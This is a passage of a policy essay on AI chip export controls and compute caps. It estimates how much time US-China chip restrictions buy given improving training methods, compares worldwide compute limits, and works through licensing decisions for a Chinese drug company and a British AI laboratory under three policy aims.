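The gap in compute could matter much more if self-improving AI gave the leading country a sudden advantage in everything at once. Rhodium identifies this as the fundamental disagreement. Some expect a turning point after which the leading country has a decisive advantage, while others expect gradual effects. If there is a turning point, a lead of a few months in compute could become a large lead in weapons, so a separate estimate of the chips' military value would add little. If the effects are gradual, armies would have time to copy, adapt and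 defend, and analysts would still have to estimate that value task by task.

Bauschard asks why those who expect the turning point assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, fuel and allies. Amodei would presumably answer that this is the reason to slow down. But then a larger compute lead is useful to him mainly for the extra time it provides, and chip controls can add only a limited amount of time.

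### How better methods weaken chip controls

AI laboratories improve their models by using more compute and by finding methods that need less compute for the same result. Better methods weaken any control based on counting chips. The AI Diffusion Rule treated 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for a dangerous model. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a laboratory could build an equally capable model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

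A rough calculation converts Rhodium's gaps into time. Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by *r* every year. If a policy widens the gap from *g*₁ to *g*₂, a Chinese laboratory relying on better methods alone would need

*t* = ln(*g*₂ ÷ *g*₁) ÷ ln *r*

extra years to make up the difference. The table compares strict enforcement with looser terms for a slow and a fast rate of improvement.

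| Yearly improvement in methods | 2027 (7 to 12 times) | 2030, slow Chinese production (5 to 17 times) | 2030, fast Chinese production (3 to 5 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Strict enforcement in 2027 would thus extend a lead of six to nine months by three to six months, to a total of 9 to 15 months. That might allow one extra year of safety work, but not two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and on these figures no chip policy could provide that much time.

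The calculation leaves out two important effects. Chinese laboratories can copy American methods, which would shorten the delay. But finding better methods takes experiments that need compute, so a laboratory with fewer chips should also discover less. If this second effect is strong, controls would hold China back for longer than the table suggests.

Some researchers would rather measure progress directly. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model compresses the information in text after its first stage of training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss falls whether a laboratory buys more chips or finds better methods, so it suits the aim of slowing AI better than TPP does. Anthropic's chief science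 officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) by publishing the company's own figures, but warned of drawbacks. The measure does not account for the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. It would also be hard to use for export controls, since American officials could not measure the loss of an unpublished Chinese model without the developer's help.

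### Limits that would bind the United States too

Chip controls on one country mainly change who has the compute. If China's compute in 2027 is counted as 1 unit, Rhodium's figures put the United States at 7. Strict enforcement would deprive China of about 0.42 units. If American laboratories bought all of those chips, their compute would rise by 6%. China would slow down considerably, but the leading laboratories would speed up slightly, and anyone worried about what those laboratories might build would want them to slow down. This is why Amodei's plan needs a separate domestic law.

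A worldwide limit would apply to the United States and China alike. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume development only if China refused and seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while using other means to slow China. Lifland thus treats measures against China as a fallback, while Amodei would keep them in place throughout.

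The simplest worldwide limit would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, but the same compute would train a more capable model each year as methods improved. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would be enough after three years to train a model that once needed 2.7 × 10²⁷. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap and would argue over each reduction. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. This would slow the discovery of better methods as well as the training of larger models, although inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use.

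Amodei suggested a similar cap in September, but Parekh reports that he now prefers to let a qualified agency block models whose abilities reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei thinks this would reward companies for making models safer. Parekh adds that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, unlike thresholds based on ability. Such a cap would reduce Nvidia's sales in its largest markets, whereas controls on China reduce them in only one country.

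Verification would depend on knowing where the chips are. Large data centres are hard to hide, as Epoch's satellite study of the Huawei campus suggests. Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. If Nanos and colleagues are right about how many restricted chips have reached China, an inspector who started from official sales records would miss perhaps a million of them. For verification, selling a chip openly under inspection is better than refusing the sale and sending the buyer to a smuggler, though an official who wanted only to keep a lead over China would see the inspected sale as a setback.

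The United States could not impose a worldwide limit through its present export law, because the 2018 Act gives BIS no power to stop Nvidia from selling chips to a laboratory in California. Congress would have to pass a new law, and China would have to accept inspections of its factories and data centres. This makes a worldwide limit much harder to achieve than an export ban, but only a worldwide limit would reliably slow the leading laboratories as well as their rivals.

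### Two orders under three aims

Suppose two buyers apply to buy H200s. A Chinese drug company with no known military ties wants 2,000 to train models that predict how proteins behave. A British AI laboratory wants 100,000 to train general-purpose models and have them carry out AI research. The training times assume, as before, that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| | Chinese drug company | British AI laboratory |
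|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | 4 years | 1 month |
| Military-use aim | Allow, with inspections, if diversion is unlikely | Allow, if the laboratory can protect its models |
| Technology-lead aim | Refuse, or count the chips against a national limit | Allow, perhaps after American orders |
| Slowing aim, applied to China | Allow only if the company does no general AI research | Allow, if the laboratory obeys the same waiting period as American ones |
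| Slowing aim, applied to everyone | Allow within a quota | Refuse, and refuse the same order from California |

If the aim is to prevent military use, the risk of selling to the drug company depends on how many of its chips are diverted. The imaginary military laboratory would need 400 days to finish the warship model without those chips, 333 days with 1% of them, and 200 days with 5%. Officials would have to decide whether inspections could keep diversion near 1%, and whether delaying the model was worth refusing a $60 million sale.

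An official concerned with the technology lead over China would worry little about one Chinese company's order for 2,000 chips. But after approving it, the official could not easily refuse the next five hundred Chinese companies with equally harmless plans, so it makes more sense to decide how much compute all such companies should receive in total. The British order causes little concern because it strengthens an ally without reducing the lead over China. An official who wanted an American lead over every country might still put American customers first.

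The answers differ most over the British laboratory. Officials pursuing either of the other aims would probably approve its purchase within days. An official who wants to slow AI everywhere would consider it by far the more dangerous buyer, because it could train a very large model every month and use each one to help build the next. The drug company's protein models would contribute almost nothing to that process. This official would therefore refuse the British laboratory and supply the drug company, despite its being from a rival country, provided it kept to its stated use.

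That proviso would become less reliable as training methods improved. If training a dangerous model came to need only 10²⁵ operations, the drug company's chips could do it in about five months, so officials would have to review the approval regularly. Officials aiming to prevent military use would also need regular reviews, but to check whether the company had acquired military customers.

A person can have more than one of these aims. According to Hendrix, Senator Warren said at Huang's hearing that the country needs to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. She then said that, whatever people think about regulating AI in general, nobody she had met wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. A licensing officer who shared both views could reasonably deny the British laboratory a license in order to slow AI, but deny the drug company one only on evidence that its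 chips would reach the PLA.
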